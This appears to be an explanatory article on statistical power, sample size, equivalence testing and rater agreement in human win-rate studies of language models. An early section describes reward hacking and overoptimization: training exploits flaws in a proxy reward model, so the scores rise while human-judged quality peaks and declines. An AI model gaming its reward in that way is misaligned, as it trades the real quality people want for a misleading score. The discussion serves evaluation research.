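# How much small human win-rate studies can show: statistical power and rater agreement

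## What a human win-rate study measures and why papers rely on it

In a human win-rate study, people read two answers to the same request, each from a different language model, and choose the one they prefer. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. The win rate is the share of these choices, excluding ties, that favour one model over the other. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) called win rates the "de facto standard" for comparing models trained to follow instructions.

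Win-rate studies are especially important in research on preference optimization, a family of training methods that treat people's choices as the measure of a good answer. Papers in this field often base a claim of improvement on a few hundred judgments from one or two dozen raters. Two raters who see the same answers typically make the same choice 65 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they chose at random.

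### Preference optimization in outline

For many tasks, such as summarizing a text or giving advice, nobody can write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used such preferences to train a language model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They started with a model that could already write passable summaries of Reddit posts, sampled several summaries of each post, and paid raters to pick the better of two. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which summary a rater would prefer. It gives each summary a single score, the reward, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring summaries. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model was trained only on text like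 the starting model's.

Developers use a reward model to save money. Training samples so many answers that asking people about each one in real time would cost too much, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can also do without a separate reward model. Its method, DPO, directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and adjusts most strongly on the examples that the language model currently ranks in the wrong order. Both methods produce a preference-optimized model, which is a language model trained to produce answers that people, or a model of people, prefer.

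### Why a rising reward proves little

Training produces its own measure of progress, the average reward, which nearly always rises but is weak evidence of better answers. The reward model was trained on a limited set of choices about a narrow range of texts, and training favors whatever scores well, including texts that the reward model overrates.

Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of language models against one reward model with increasing strength, then asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with summaries written by people. Raters liked the summaries better after light optimization. With stronger optimization, their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, which eventually ran opposite to the human choices. The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, raters preferred the edited version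 76.4 percent of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern in an artificial setting. They used a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and declined. Gao and colleagues left out human raters because an accurate estimate of a preference rate takes many human labels, and even more when the difference is small, a problem that every small human study shares.

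DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that it shows the same rise and fall, sometimes before training has gone through the data once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern consistent across training methods and model sizes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating the finished system with human judgments that were not used in training, alongside safety tests and other checks.

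### The steps of a study

Researchers draw a sample of prompts, preferably ones that resemble the requests the models will receive in use. Both models answer every prompt, and each prompt with its two answers forms a pair. The researchers remove the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers so that neither a model's reputation nor its place on the screen can sway the choice. Raters choose the answer they prefer in each pair, and the researchers count how often each model's answer is chosen.

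*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) follows these steps closely. The researchers collected 20 story premises and had models write a story for each in three match-ups, which gave 60 pairs. Seven students of English and psychology read each pair side by side, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which story. They had to choose one story and could not call a tie. In the match-up between GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, 60.0 percent of the 140 overall judgments favoured GPT-5.

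When a study allows ties, the win rate depends on how they are counted. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) discards them, while *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts each tie as half a win. If a study had 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses, the win rate would be 62.5 percent with ties discarded and 60 percent with ties counted as half a win.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the true win rate of model B over model A as the probability that a judgment favours B, averaged over all prompts in some population and all the answers the two models might give to each. A study covers only a few of those prompts and usually one answer from each model, so the win rate it reports is an estimate. Lee uses the term "preference margin" for the distance between the true win rate and 50 percent, so a true win rate of 60 percent is a margin of 10 percentage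 points.

A win rate also depends on the question raters answer, so it is hard to interpret without that question. Shaib and colleagues had raters rank summaries of the same 100 news articles under several instructions. Raters favoured the model StableLM over FlanT5 in 54 percent of cases when asked simply for their preference, but favoured FlanT5 in 53 percent when asked to imagine that they were monitoring the news for important world events. StableLM's win rate against GPT-4 was 21 percent under the general instruction and 76 percent when raters were asked which summary best captured the main details.

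### Comparing models and vouching for a model judge

The obvious use of a win rate is to decide which of two models is better, and in that case the human choices are themselves the finding. Stiennon and colleagues reported that raters preferred the summaries of their small preference-optimized model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

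Many papers use a small human win-rate study to show that a model judge can be trusted. The judge is a language model that makes most of the comparisons in place of human raters, whose judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Rafailov and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2023. More recently, Bell and colleagues trained models to reason about written principles and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge for all their main results. To check the judge, they recruited 162 raters, who made five comparisons each. On principles that the models had not met in training, 76.0 percent of human judgments favoured the new method, compared with 90.7 percent of the judge's on the same items. The judge and the raters agreed on the winner, but the judge's preference was about 41 points above an even split and the raters' was 26. On legal prompts, the judge was less favourable to the new method than the raters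 were. Bell and colleagues had trouble validating the judge on those prompts and kept the legal results out of their main findings.

A small sample is riskier in this second use. If a study wrongly validates a judge, the error affects every result the judge later produces, rather than a single comparison.

### Human choices as the true reward

Reward hacking occurs when training exploits flaws in a reward and quality suffers. Theoretical work on it distinguishes the proxy reward that training maximizes from the true reward that people care about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and others, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the starting model's answers is hackable if the model that maximizes it earns less true reward, on average, than the starting model did. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in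 Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimization against the proxy increases or has a single turning point, beyond which further optimization lowers it.

Both analyses assume that a true reward exists but don't need to observe it, whereas an experimenter does. Gao and colleagues could use their gold model because they had defined its score as the true reward. Ordinary summaries or advice have no such model, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes the true reward as "often unavailable", while naming human preference as an example of what it might be. Researchers therefore use blind human choices instead. If raters prefer the starting model's answers to the trained model's, researchers take this as a sign that training has lowered the true reward.

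The substitution is reasonable but imperfect. A win rate records how often one model's answer is better, but not by how much, so a model could win most comparisons narrowly, lose the rest badly and have the lower average reward. Turning a win rate into a difference in reward requires a further assumption, usually the Bradley–Terry model. A win rate also depends on whose preferences are counted. Bell and colleagues caution that human evaluation is "not necessarily ground truth", since reasonable people may read the same principle differently.

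### Reading a result of 60 wins in 100

Suppose 100 raters each judge one pair of answers, every pair has a different prompt, and 60 raters choose the new model's answer. Another 100 raters with another 100 prompts would probably not produce exactly 60 wins. The difference between the observed win rate and the true one is the sampling error. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points.

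The simplest 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed win rate, here from 50.4 to 69.6 percent. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses this formula for a blind survey of 107 people. The 95 percent means that if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true win rate.

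A significance test assumes that raters have no preference, so that each judgment is a coin flip, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in either direction. The exact probability, called the p-value, is 5.7 percent. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5 percent, so 60 wins in 100 just misses, while 61 wins would give a p-value of 3.5 percent. The interval above just excludes 50 percent, but it disagrees with the test only because the simple interval is an approximation. A result this close to the threshold doesn't support a strong conclusion either way.

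Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. If the true win rate is 60 percent, a study of 100 independent judgments will reach the 61 wins needed for significance only about 46 percent of the time. Power rises quickly as the difference grows. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether models favour their own medical answers, calculated that about 114 observations would detect a win rate of 65 percent with 90 percent power. A non-significant result from a study with low power provides little information, and Lee warns against reading it as evidence that two models are equally good.

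### Prompts, raters and chance

The coin-flip arithmetic holds only if judgments are independent. Real studies reuse prompts and raters, and both add uncertainty.

One model may be stronger on some prompts and weaker on others, so the win rate depends on which prompts the researchers happened to draw. Shaib and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 100 articles. A few samples of 25 articles reversed the preference between two models. No sample of 50 did, although the size of the preference still varied considerably. They concluded that 50 prompts are enough to identify the better model, but that is too optimistic for close contests. If the true win rate is 54 percent and each article receives one judgment, a new sample of 50 would favor the wrong model roughly a quarter of the time under a simple binomial model.

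Raters differ too. Among the seven readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, one preferred the story from the reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem before answering) in 80 percent of the 60 pairs, and another in 36.7 percent. A different group of seven could have produced a noticeably different total. When two answers are close, even the same person might choose differently on another day, and if the study doesn't allow ties, a rater with no preference still has to pick one.

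Together, these sources of variation add substantially to the uncertainty around GPT-5's 60.0 percent win rate in that study. Treating the 140 judgments as independent coin flips would give an interval from about 52 to 68 percent, which excludes an even split. The researchers used a statistical model that allows for differences between pairs and between raters, and got an interval from 43.4 to 77.5 percent, which is about twice as wide and includes 50. Having the same seven people judge the same twenty pairs again would have reduced only the uncertainty due to chance in each choice. The researchers would have needed more stories and more readers to reduce the rest.

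## Deciding how many judgments to collect

The number of judgments a study needs depends mainly on the smallest preference margin it should be able to detect. Halving that margin quadruples the number. About 200 independent judgments are usually enough to detect a true win rate of 60 percent, but detecting one of 52 percent takes nearly 5,000.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose a study collects n independent judgments, with ties discarded. If the two models were equally good, the observed win rate would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n), or 0.5 ÷ √n. A win rate is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 of these standard errors from 50 percent.

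If the true margin were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed win rate would fall short of the threshold about half the time, and power would be only 50 percent. To reach 80 percent power, the true margin must exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value only 20 percent of the time. The required margin is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 ÷ √n, and solving for n gives:

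n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (4 × margin²) ≈ 1.96 ÷ margin²

The margin is expressed as a proportion, so a margin of 10 percentage points is 0.10 and requires 196 judgments. The second 1.96 matches the first only by coincidence. For 90 percent power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which changes the formula to 2.63 ÷ margin² and raises the requirement for a 10-point margin to 263 judgments.

The table applies the formula at 80 percent power. The last column gives the fewest wins that an exact test would call significant.

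| Independent judgments | Minimum detectable difference | True win rate at that difference | Fewest wins for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 points | 64.0% | 61 (61.0%) |
| 200 | 9.9 points | 59.9% | 115 (57.5%) |
| 300 | 8.1 points | 58.1% | 168 (56.0%) |
| 500 | 6.3 points | 56.3% | 273 (54.6%) |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 54.4% | 532 (53.2%) |
| 4,900 | 2.0 points | 52.0% | 2,520 (51.4%) |

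The minimum detectable difference is larger than the smallest significant difference. With 200 judgments, 115 wins (57.5 percent) is significant, but if the true win rate were 57.5 percent, only about half of studies of that size would reach 115 wins.

These numbers are minimums. The formula slightly overstates power for small samples. With 100 judgments and a true win rate of 64 percent, the exact test has about 77 percent power. Shared prompts, shared raters and ties all raise the number of judgments needed. In the Chatbot Arena data that Lee analysed, the median tie rate was 11.4 percent across model pairs and 21.1 percent among close pairs. At a tie rate of 21.1 percent, a study would have to collect about 1,270 judgments to have 1,000 without ties.

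### How large margins tend to be

Nobody knows the true margin before a study, but past comparisons suggest what to expect. Lee used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers, and MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks. He kept 34 Arena model pairs with at least 200 votes each, excluding ties, and 15 MT-Bench pairs. For each source, he ranked the pairs by margin and calculated how many judgments would give 90 percent power.

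| Position among the pairs, from the closest | Arena margin | Judgments needed | MT-Bench margin | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8.2 points | 395 | 4.7 points | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 points | 73 | 18.7 points | 75 |
| Median | 32.1 points | 26 | 28.5 points | 32 |

A typical pair was easy to separate. The median Arena margin corresponds to a win rate of 82 percent, which 26 judgments would usually detect. But these pairs include models of very different ability. Papers on preference optimization often compare a model with its own starting point or a close rival, so the close pairs are probably a better guide for them. Six of the 34 Arena pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and their median margin of 7.2 points requires 506 judgments. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were that close, and their median of 3.7 points requires 1,878.

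With so few model pairs, the figures for close contests are very uncertain. When Lee repeatedly resampled the pairs, the 95 percent interval for the Arena's 10th percentile ran from 5.7 to 18.6 points, which by the formula means from about 810 judgments down to about 76. The MT-Bench interval ran from 0.7 to 23.0 points, or from more than 50,000 judgments down to about 50. An appendix on ties also gives the Arena's 10th percentile as 13.3 points instead of 8.2, with ties discarded in both cases. The data show that some contests are close enough to need hundreds or thousands of judgments, but not how common such contests are.

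Lee also found close contests in other fields. In BigCodeArena, where people compare working computer programs, 41 percent of 66 model pairs had margins of 10 points or less. That share is hard to interpret because he included pairs with as few as 10 judgments. A win rate based on 10 judgments has a standard error of about 16 points, so chance alone could move many pairs into or out of the close group.

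### Whether clever allocation can reduce the number

Lee proved that concentrating judgments on the prompts that best separate two models doesn't help reduce the number needed when the difference between the models is spread evenly across types of prompt. Each judgment supplies information roughly proportional to the square of the margin on its prompt, so if the margins are about the same everywhere, the total depends only on how many judgments there are. In that case, no method does better, beyond a constant factor, than giving each type its proportional share.

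When the differences between models are concentrated in certain prompt types, a study can first collect some judgments on every type, then collect the rest on the types with the largest apparent margins. Lee tested this two-stage method by replaying existing votes. It brought no average improvement on the Arena data and raised average power on MT-Bench from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. The method also changes what the study measures, because the win rate on selected prompts can differ from the win rate on the requests the models will receive in use.

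A more promising idea is to choose prompts on which people's preferences are more consistent. For model pairs that appeared in both sources, the win rate varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on the Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee concludes that curated prompts produce larger margins and make differences easier to detect. His percentiles don't support the claim about margins, because MT-Bench has the smaller margin in every row of the table above. The two sources also cover different sets of model pairs, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the prompts.

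### Why a small pilot is a poor guide

Lee recommends estimating the margin with a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgments, then using the formula to set the full sample size. In his example, a pilot of 50 judgments produces a win rate of 56 percent, so the estimated margin is 6 points. The formula then gives a sample size of about 731 judgments for 90 percent power.

A win rate from 50 judgments has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the estimated margin. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 70 percent. If the true win rate is at the top of that range, fewer than 70 judgments would be enough to detect the difference, but if it is 50 percent, there is no difference to detect and no sample would be large enough.

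Suppose the true win rate is 56 percent. About 24 percent of such pilots would show a win rate of 62 percent or more, which would call for a full study of no more than 183 judgments. A study of 183 judgments would have only about 37 percent power. Another 24 percent of pilots would show a tie or a lead for the worse model. Researchers who continue only after an encouraging pilot therefore tend to plan studies that are too small.

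A pilot can still reveal a very large difference, and it can help find unclear instructions or estimate the tie rate. A better basis for the sample size is the smallest margin that would matter. If a 3-point improvement would not justify adopting a new training method but a 6-point one would, the study should be able to detect 6 points, which takes about 545 judgments at 80 percent power. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann recommend this approach in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), a study of machine translation. When the budget is fixed, they suggest calculating the smallest difference the study could reliably detect and asking whether smaller differences would matter.

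### An older diagnosis and a general recipe

Human evaluations were often too small even before today's language models. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 41 papers with human evaluations from a 2019 conference on language processing. Of the 117 comparisons in those papers, 69 percent used 100 or fewer items and only 18 percent used more than 200. The most common design had three raters score each of 100 items. With typical variation between raters and items, that design had adequate power only if the models differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. This threshold is for ratings, so it doesn't carry over directly to win rates, which come from choices between two answers. The papers also didn't report the number of ratings per item for 34 percent of experiments.

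Card and colleagues explained power with a case in which 65 percent of all people prefer system B. A study would detect this preference more than 80 percent of the time with a sample of 100 people, but only about 30 percent of the time with a sample of 25.

They also gave a recipe that works when no simple formula fits:

1. Choose the statistical test that the study will use.
2. Assume a true win rate and write a short program that generates artificial judgments from it.
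3. Generate thousands of artificial studies of the planned size.
4. Run the test on each one. The power is the share of studies with a significant result in the right direction.

For independent judgments, the program simply simulates flips of a biased coin, and the result closely matches the formula. Simulation is useful because researchers can add complications, such as prompts that favour one model or raters who lean the same way on every pair. Card and colleagues advise repeating the calculation for a range of plausible win rates, since any single assumption may be wrong.

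### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A study with low power can easily miss a real difference, and it tends to overstate the differences it does find. In the sample of 25 people, at least 18 (72 percent) must prefer system B for the result to be significant, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the true 65 percent.

Card and colleagues describe two kinds of error, using terms from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. A magnitude error is the average factor by which significant results exaggerate the true difference. A sign error is a significant result in the opposite direction to the true difference.

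Both are severe when the true margin is small. Suppose 1,000 research teams each collect 200 independent judgments, and the new model's true win rate is 52 percent. About 73 teams will get a significant result. Of these, about 69 will find the new model better and 4 will find it worse, so roughly 1 in 17 significant results will favor the wrong model. All 73 teams will report a margin of at least 7.5 points, and the average will be about 8.8, more than four times the true margin of 2. If journals and conferences publish only the significant results, readers will conclude that the new model is much better when it is only slightly better.

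With a true win rate of 60 percent, the same 200 judgments give nearly 80 percent power. Significant results show an average margin of about 11.3 points, compared with the true margin of 10, and sign errors almost disappear. Card and colleagues found a similar contrast in accuracy tests of two models that differed by 2 points and agreed on 90 percent of questions. A test of 500 questions had about 25 percent power and exaggerated significant differences by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, power rose to nearly 80 percent and the factor fell to 1.1.

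A p-value just below 5 percent is weak assurance that a repeat study would also reach significance. If a study finds 61 wins in 100 and the true win rate is also 61 percent, a second study of the same size has only about a 54 percent chance of reaching significance. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, makes the same point about accuracy tests. One published difference between two models had a p-value of 4.9 percent, but the test had only about half the questions needed to detect a difference of that size with 80 percent power.

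Researchers sometimes calculate a study's power afterwards by treating the observed win rate as the true one. Card and colleagues advise against this because the result only restates the p-value. The observed win rate may also be exaggerated, which would make the calculated power too high.

### What a claim of equality requires

If a new model wins 53 of 100 judgments, the difference is not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 43 to 63 percent, so the result is compatible with the two models being equally good, but also with a 10-point advantage for the new model.

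To support a claim of equality, researchers first have to decide how large a difference they would consider negligible, and then try to rule out anything larger. The standard method, two one-sided tests, checks separately that the true difference is below the upper limit and above the lower one. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since researchers must demonstrate equivalence instead of just failing to find a difference. They compute a 90 percent confidence interval and check that all of it lies within the limits. The interval is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent error rate.

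A large human study of watermarking shows how the two questions can have different answers. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a program recognize AI-generated text. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) wanted to show that their watermark, *TextSeal*, didn't affect quality, so they had three raters compare watermarked and ordinary answers to each of 6,000 questions in five languages. They took the majority choice for each question and set the limits at a 5-percentage-point difference between the shares of all questions won by watermarked and ordinary answers.

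On the 1,000 Arabic questions, the watermarked answer won 201 times, the ordinary answer won 181 times, and the rest were ties. The difference was not significant (p = 0.33), but its 90 percent interval reached 5.2 points, just outside the limit, so the Arabic results didn't establish equivalence. The other four languages passed the equivalence test, as did the combined results, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.4 points.

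The limits are looser than they look when there are many ties. About 79 percent of the 6,000 questions ended in a tie, and Sander and colleagues kept the ties in the denominator. A 5-point difference with ties included would correspond to a win rate of about 62 percent without them, which few people would call equal. Their combined result was much closer to equal than the limits required. The watermarked answers won 50.9 percent of the 1,263 questions that had a winner, with a 90 percent interval, calculated from the published counts, of about 48.6 to 53.2 percent.

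The choice of limits can also decide the result of an equivalence test. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people rated the output of two systems on a five-point scale, and the limit for equivalence was 0.25 points. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The systems passed because the interval was within that limit, even though all of it was above zero. They would have failed with a limit of 0.2. Researchers should therefore choose and justify the limit before they see the results.

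The sample size for an equivalence claim follows from the same reasoning as before. The 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed win rate. If the models are truly equal, the observed win rate will be within 1.28 standard errors of 50 percent in 80 percent of studies. The limit must therefore be at least 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors from 50 percent, which gives:

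n = (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ (4 × limit²) ≈ 2.14 ÷ limit²

If two models are exactly equal, a study needs about 860 independent judgments to rule out margins above 5 points and about 5,350 to rule out margins above 2 points. If the true margin is 2.5 points, ruling out margins above 5 points takes nearly 2,500 judgments, because the true margin is already halfway to that limit.

A study of 200 judgments can't establish equivalence within 5 points, whatever the result. Even a 100 to 100 split has a 90 percent interval from 44.2 to 55.8 percent, which is wider than the 45 to 55 percent range allowed.

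### Several comparisons in one paper

Papers often compare a new model with several others, or report separate results for different kinds of prompts. Each test has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. With five independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With ten tests it is about 40 percent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With five comparisons, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 1 percent. Keeping the same power at the stricter threshold takes about 33 percent more judgments with three comparisons, 50 percent more with five and 70 percent more with ten. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala calculates that the sample must be 2.11 times as large.

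The Holm method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni method and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5 percent divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5 percent divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose three comparisons have p-values of 0.8, 2 and 4 percent. Only the first passes the Bonferroni threshold of 1.67 percent, but all three pass the Holm thresholds of 1.67, 2.5 and 5 percent.

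Splitting a fixed number of judgments among several comparisons reduces statistical power more than the Bonferroni correction does. With 200 judgments on one comparison, the minimum detectable difference is 9.9 points. If the researchers divide the 200 among five comparisons, each gets 40, and the minimum detectable difference rises to 22 points, or 27 with the correction. A small study is usually better off with one main comparison, chosen in advance, and any others labelled as exploratory.

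The correction should cover every test that could have produced the paper's main claim, including those the researchers ran but didn't report. Trying several rater questions, model versions or ways of counting ties also makes a false positive more likely. Kotawala fixes the set of comparisons before looking at any p-values, so the results can't influence which comparisons are included.

### Stopping when the result looks good

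Checking the results before all the judgments are in creates a similar problem. Suppose a team runs five evenly spaced tests as it collects the planned judgments, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the models are equally good, the chance of a false finding is about 14 percent instead of 5. If the team instead tests once, collects a second batch of the same size when the result isn't significant, and then tests everything together, the chance is about 8 percent. Card and colleagues point out that a team that keeps collecting and testing without limit will eventually get a significant result even when there is no difference. Early stopping also exaggerates the margin, because a study is most likely to stop when chance has widened the gap between the models.

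Researchers can check the results early if they plan for it. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from clinical trials that fixes the number of checks in advance and applies the same stricter threshold to each. With five equally spaced checks, the p-value must be below about 1.6 percent each time. A study with up to 200 judgments would then need 118 wins at the final check instead of 115. To keep 80 percent power, its maximum size would have to grow by about 23 percent, but it would often stop well before reaching it.

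Arviv and colleagues also describe planned rules for stopping a study once the difference is clearly within the limits for equivalence, or once a meaningful difference has become unlikely. They tested their approach on automatic benchmarks, but Wei and colleagues found that planned early checks also helped with human ratings of translations, achieving the same power with 18 percent fewer judgments.

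Some methods let researchers check the result after every judgment. *PACE* (2026), which tests whether a change to an AI agent is a real improvement, treats the test as a betting game. The researcher starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fixed fraction of it on the new version each time the two versions' results differ. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher can therefore stop and declare an improvement as soon as it reaches that amount.

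The same game works for win rates, with each judgment as a bet. If the researcher always bets a fifth of the money, a win multiplies it by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the researcher has about 7.5 units, which is not enough. After 63 wins and 37 losses, the researcher has about 25, which is. An ordinary one-sided test, planned for exactly 100 judgments, would need only 59 wins. The betting method needs more because it lets the researcher stop at any time. On a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, Kotawala found that continuous checking required 2.15 times as many questions as a single test at the end.

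Neither approach automatically corrects for several comparisons. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) notes that studies using planned checks have so far not corrected across model pairs, and Arviv and colleagues omitted the correction for simplicity. A team that compares its model with three others and checks each comparison five times needs to account for both the number of comparisons and the repeated checks. With the Bonferroni correction, it would set the thresholds for the five checks so that each comparison has a total false-positive rate of 1.67 percent.

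## Interpreting agreement of 65 to 75 percent between raters

People often agree only 65 to 75 percent of the time when they compare two reasonable answers, not far above the 50 percent expected from coin flips. The rate depends on how close the answers are as well as on how carefully people read them, so agreement in this range doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless. Low agreement makes a difference between models harder to detect, but it isn't a further reason to doubt a win rate that is already significant, because the disagreement has already moved that win rate towards 50 percent.

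### Agreement rates in published studies

Raters often disagreed in some of the earliest work on training language models with human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters picked the best of four short texts, so random choices would agree 25 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, but with the hired raters only 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on summaries.

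A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement throughout the project. In the main evaluations, raters choosing between two summaries agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, did no better. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with each other 73 percent of the time and with the raters 77 percent of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Rafailov and colleagues reported 65 percent agreement between raters for one comparison in their 2023 study of DPO.

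More recent studies cover a wider range of tasks. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked professionals to compare work by AI models and by other professionals in their field, such as reports and spreadsheets. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), raters compared stories written by a model before and after the study's training, and in *DramaGrow* (2026), they compared AI-written drama. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two people compared answers about medical checkups.

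| Study | Material | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 73% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work, 220 tasks | 70.8%, with partial credit for ties |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Stories, 500 comparisons, three raters | 76.8% to 84.8%, depending on the two raters |
| *DramaGrow* | Drama, 96 pairs, five raters each | 76% to 78%, calculated from the published splits |
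| *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* | Health answers, 120 pairs, two raters | 91.7% (110 of 120) |

These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies treat ties differently. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two raters gave the same verdict 44 percent of the time and picked opposite winners only 10 percent of the time. In the other 46 percent, one rater picked a winner and the other called a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues count such cases as half an agreement, which would raise the 44 percent to 67 percent. Counting everything except opposite winners as agreement would give 90 percent. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which someone had no preference, which would give another figure.

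### Why agreement rises with the quality gap

Suppose a share q of people prefers answer A to answer B. Two people chosen at random agree if both prefer A, which has probability q², or if both prefer B, which has probability (1 − q)². Adding these gives their chance of agreeing:

| Share preferring the more popular answer | Raw agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
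| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% |

Two raters often disagree even when most people prefer the same answer. If 80 percent of people prefer one answer, two people chosen at random will agree only 68 percent of the time. A study with 70 percent agreement therefore contains many pairs of answers in which one is clearly preferred.

Raters agree more when the gap in quality is larger, because fewer of them prefer the worse answer. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from the same model. They agreed about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, which were between a weaker model's summary and a human-written one. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's.

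The effect is strongest in a study of artificial speech by Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*. On pairs with a clear majority, 88.7 percent of individual raters sided with it when recordings had audible defects, compared with 76.4 percent for four commercial systems with clean sound.

Even 76.4 percent overstates the agreement, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If 15 raters all flipped coins, the winning side would still get about 60 percent of the votes on average, and keeping only pairs with clear majorities would raise that share further. Asonitis and colleagues therefore also split the 15 raters of each clean pair into random halves and compared the two halves' majorities. The majorities matched only 53 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the recordings with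 defects. If people split about 56 to 44 on every pair, the majorities would match about 53 percent of the time.

Raw agreement therefore can't show which studies had more careful raters. Even with the same raters, agreement should be higher when a paper compares its model with a much weaker one than when it compares two models of similar quality.

### Why chance-corrected agreement can be near zero

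Many papers report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts. If raters choose both options equally often, chance agreement is 50 percent, so raw agreement of 65 percent gives a kappa of 0.30 and 75 percent gives 0.50. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, Fleiss' kappa is for more than two, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when raters judge different sets of items.

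Chance agreement rises when one answer is much more common. If two raters each say "yes" to 80 percent of items, they will agree on 68 percent even if their answers are unrelated (0.8² + 0.2²), so raw agreement of 70 percent gives a kappa of only 0.06. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026), about 80 percent of raters' yes-or-no verdicts on translations were "yes". Raw agreement ranged from 69 to 77 percent across three languages, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.09 to 0.28. In *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5 percent, yet kappa was exactly 0.

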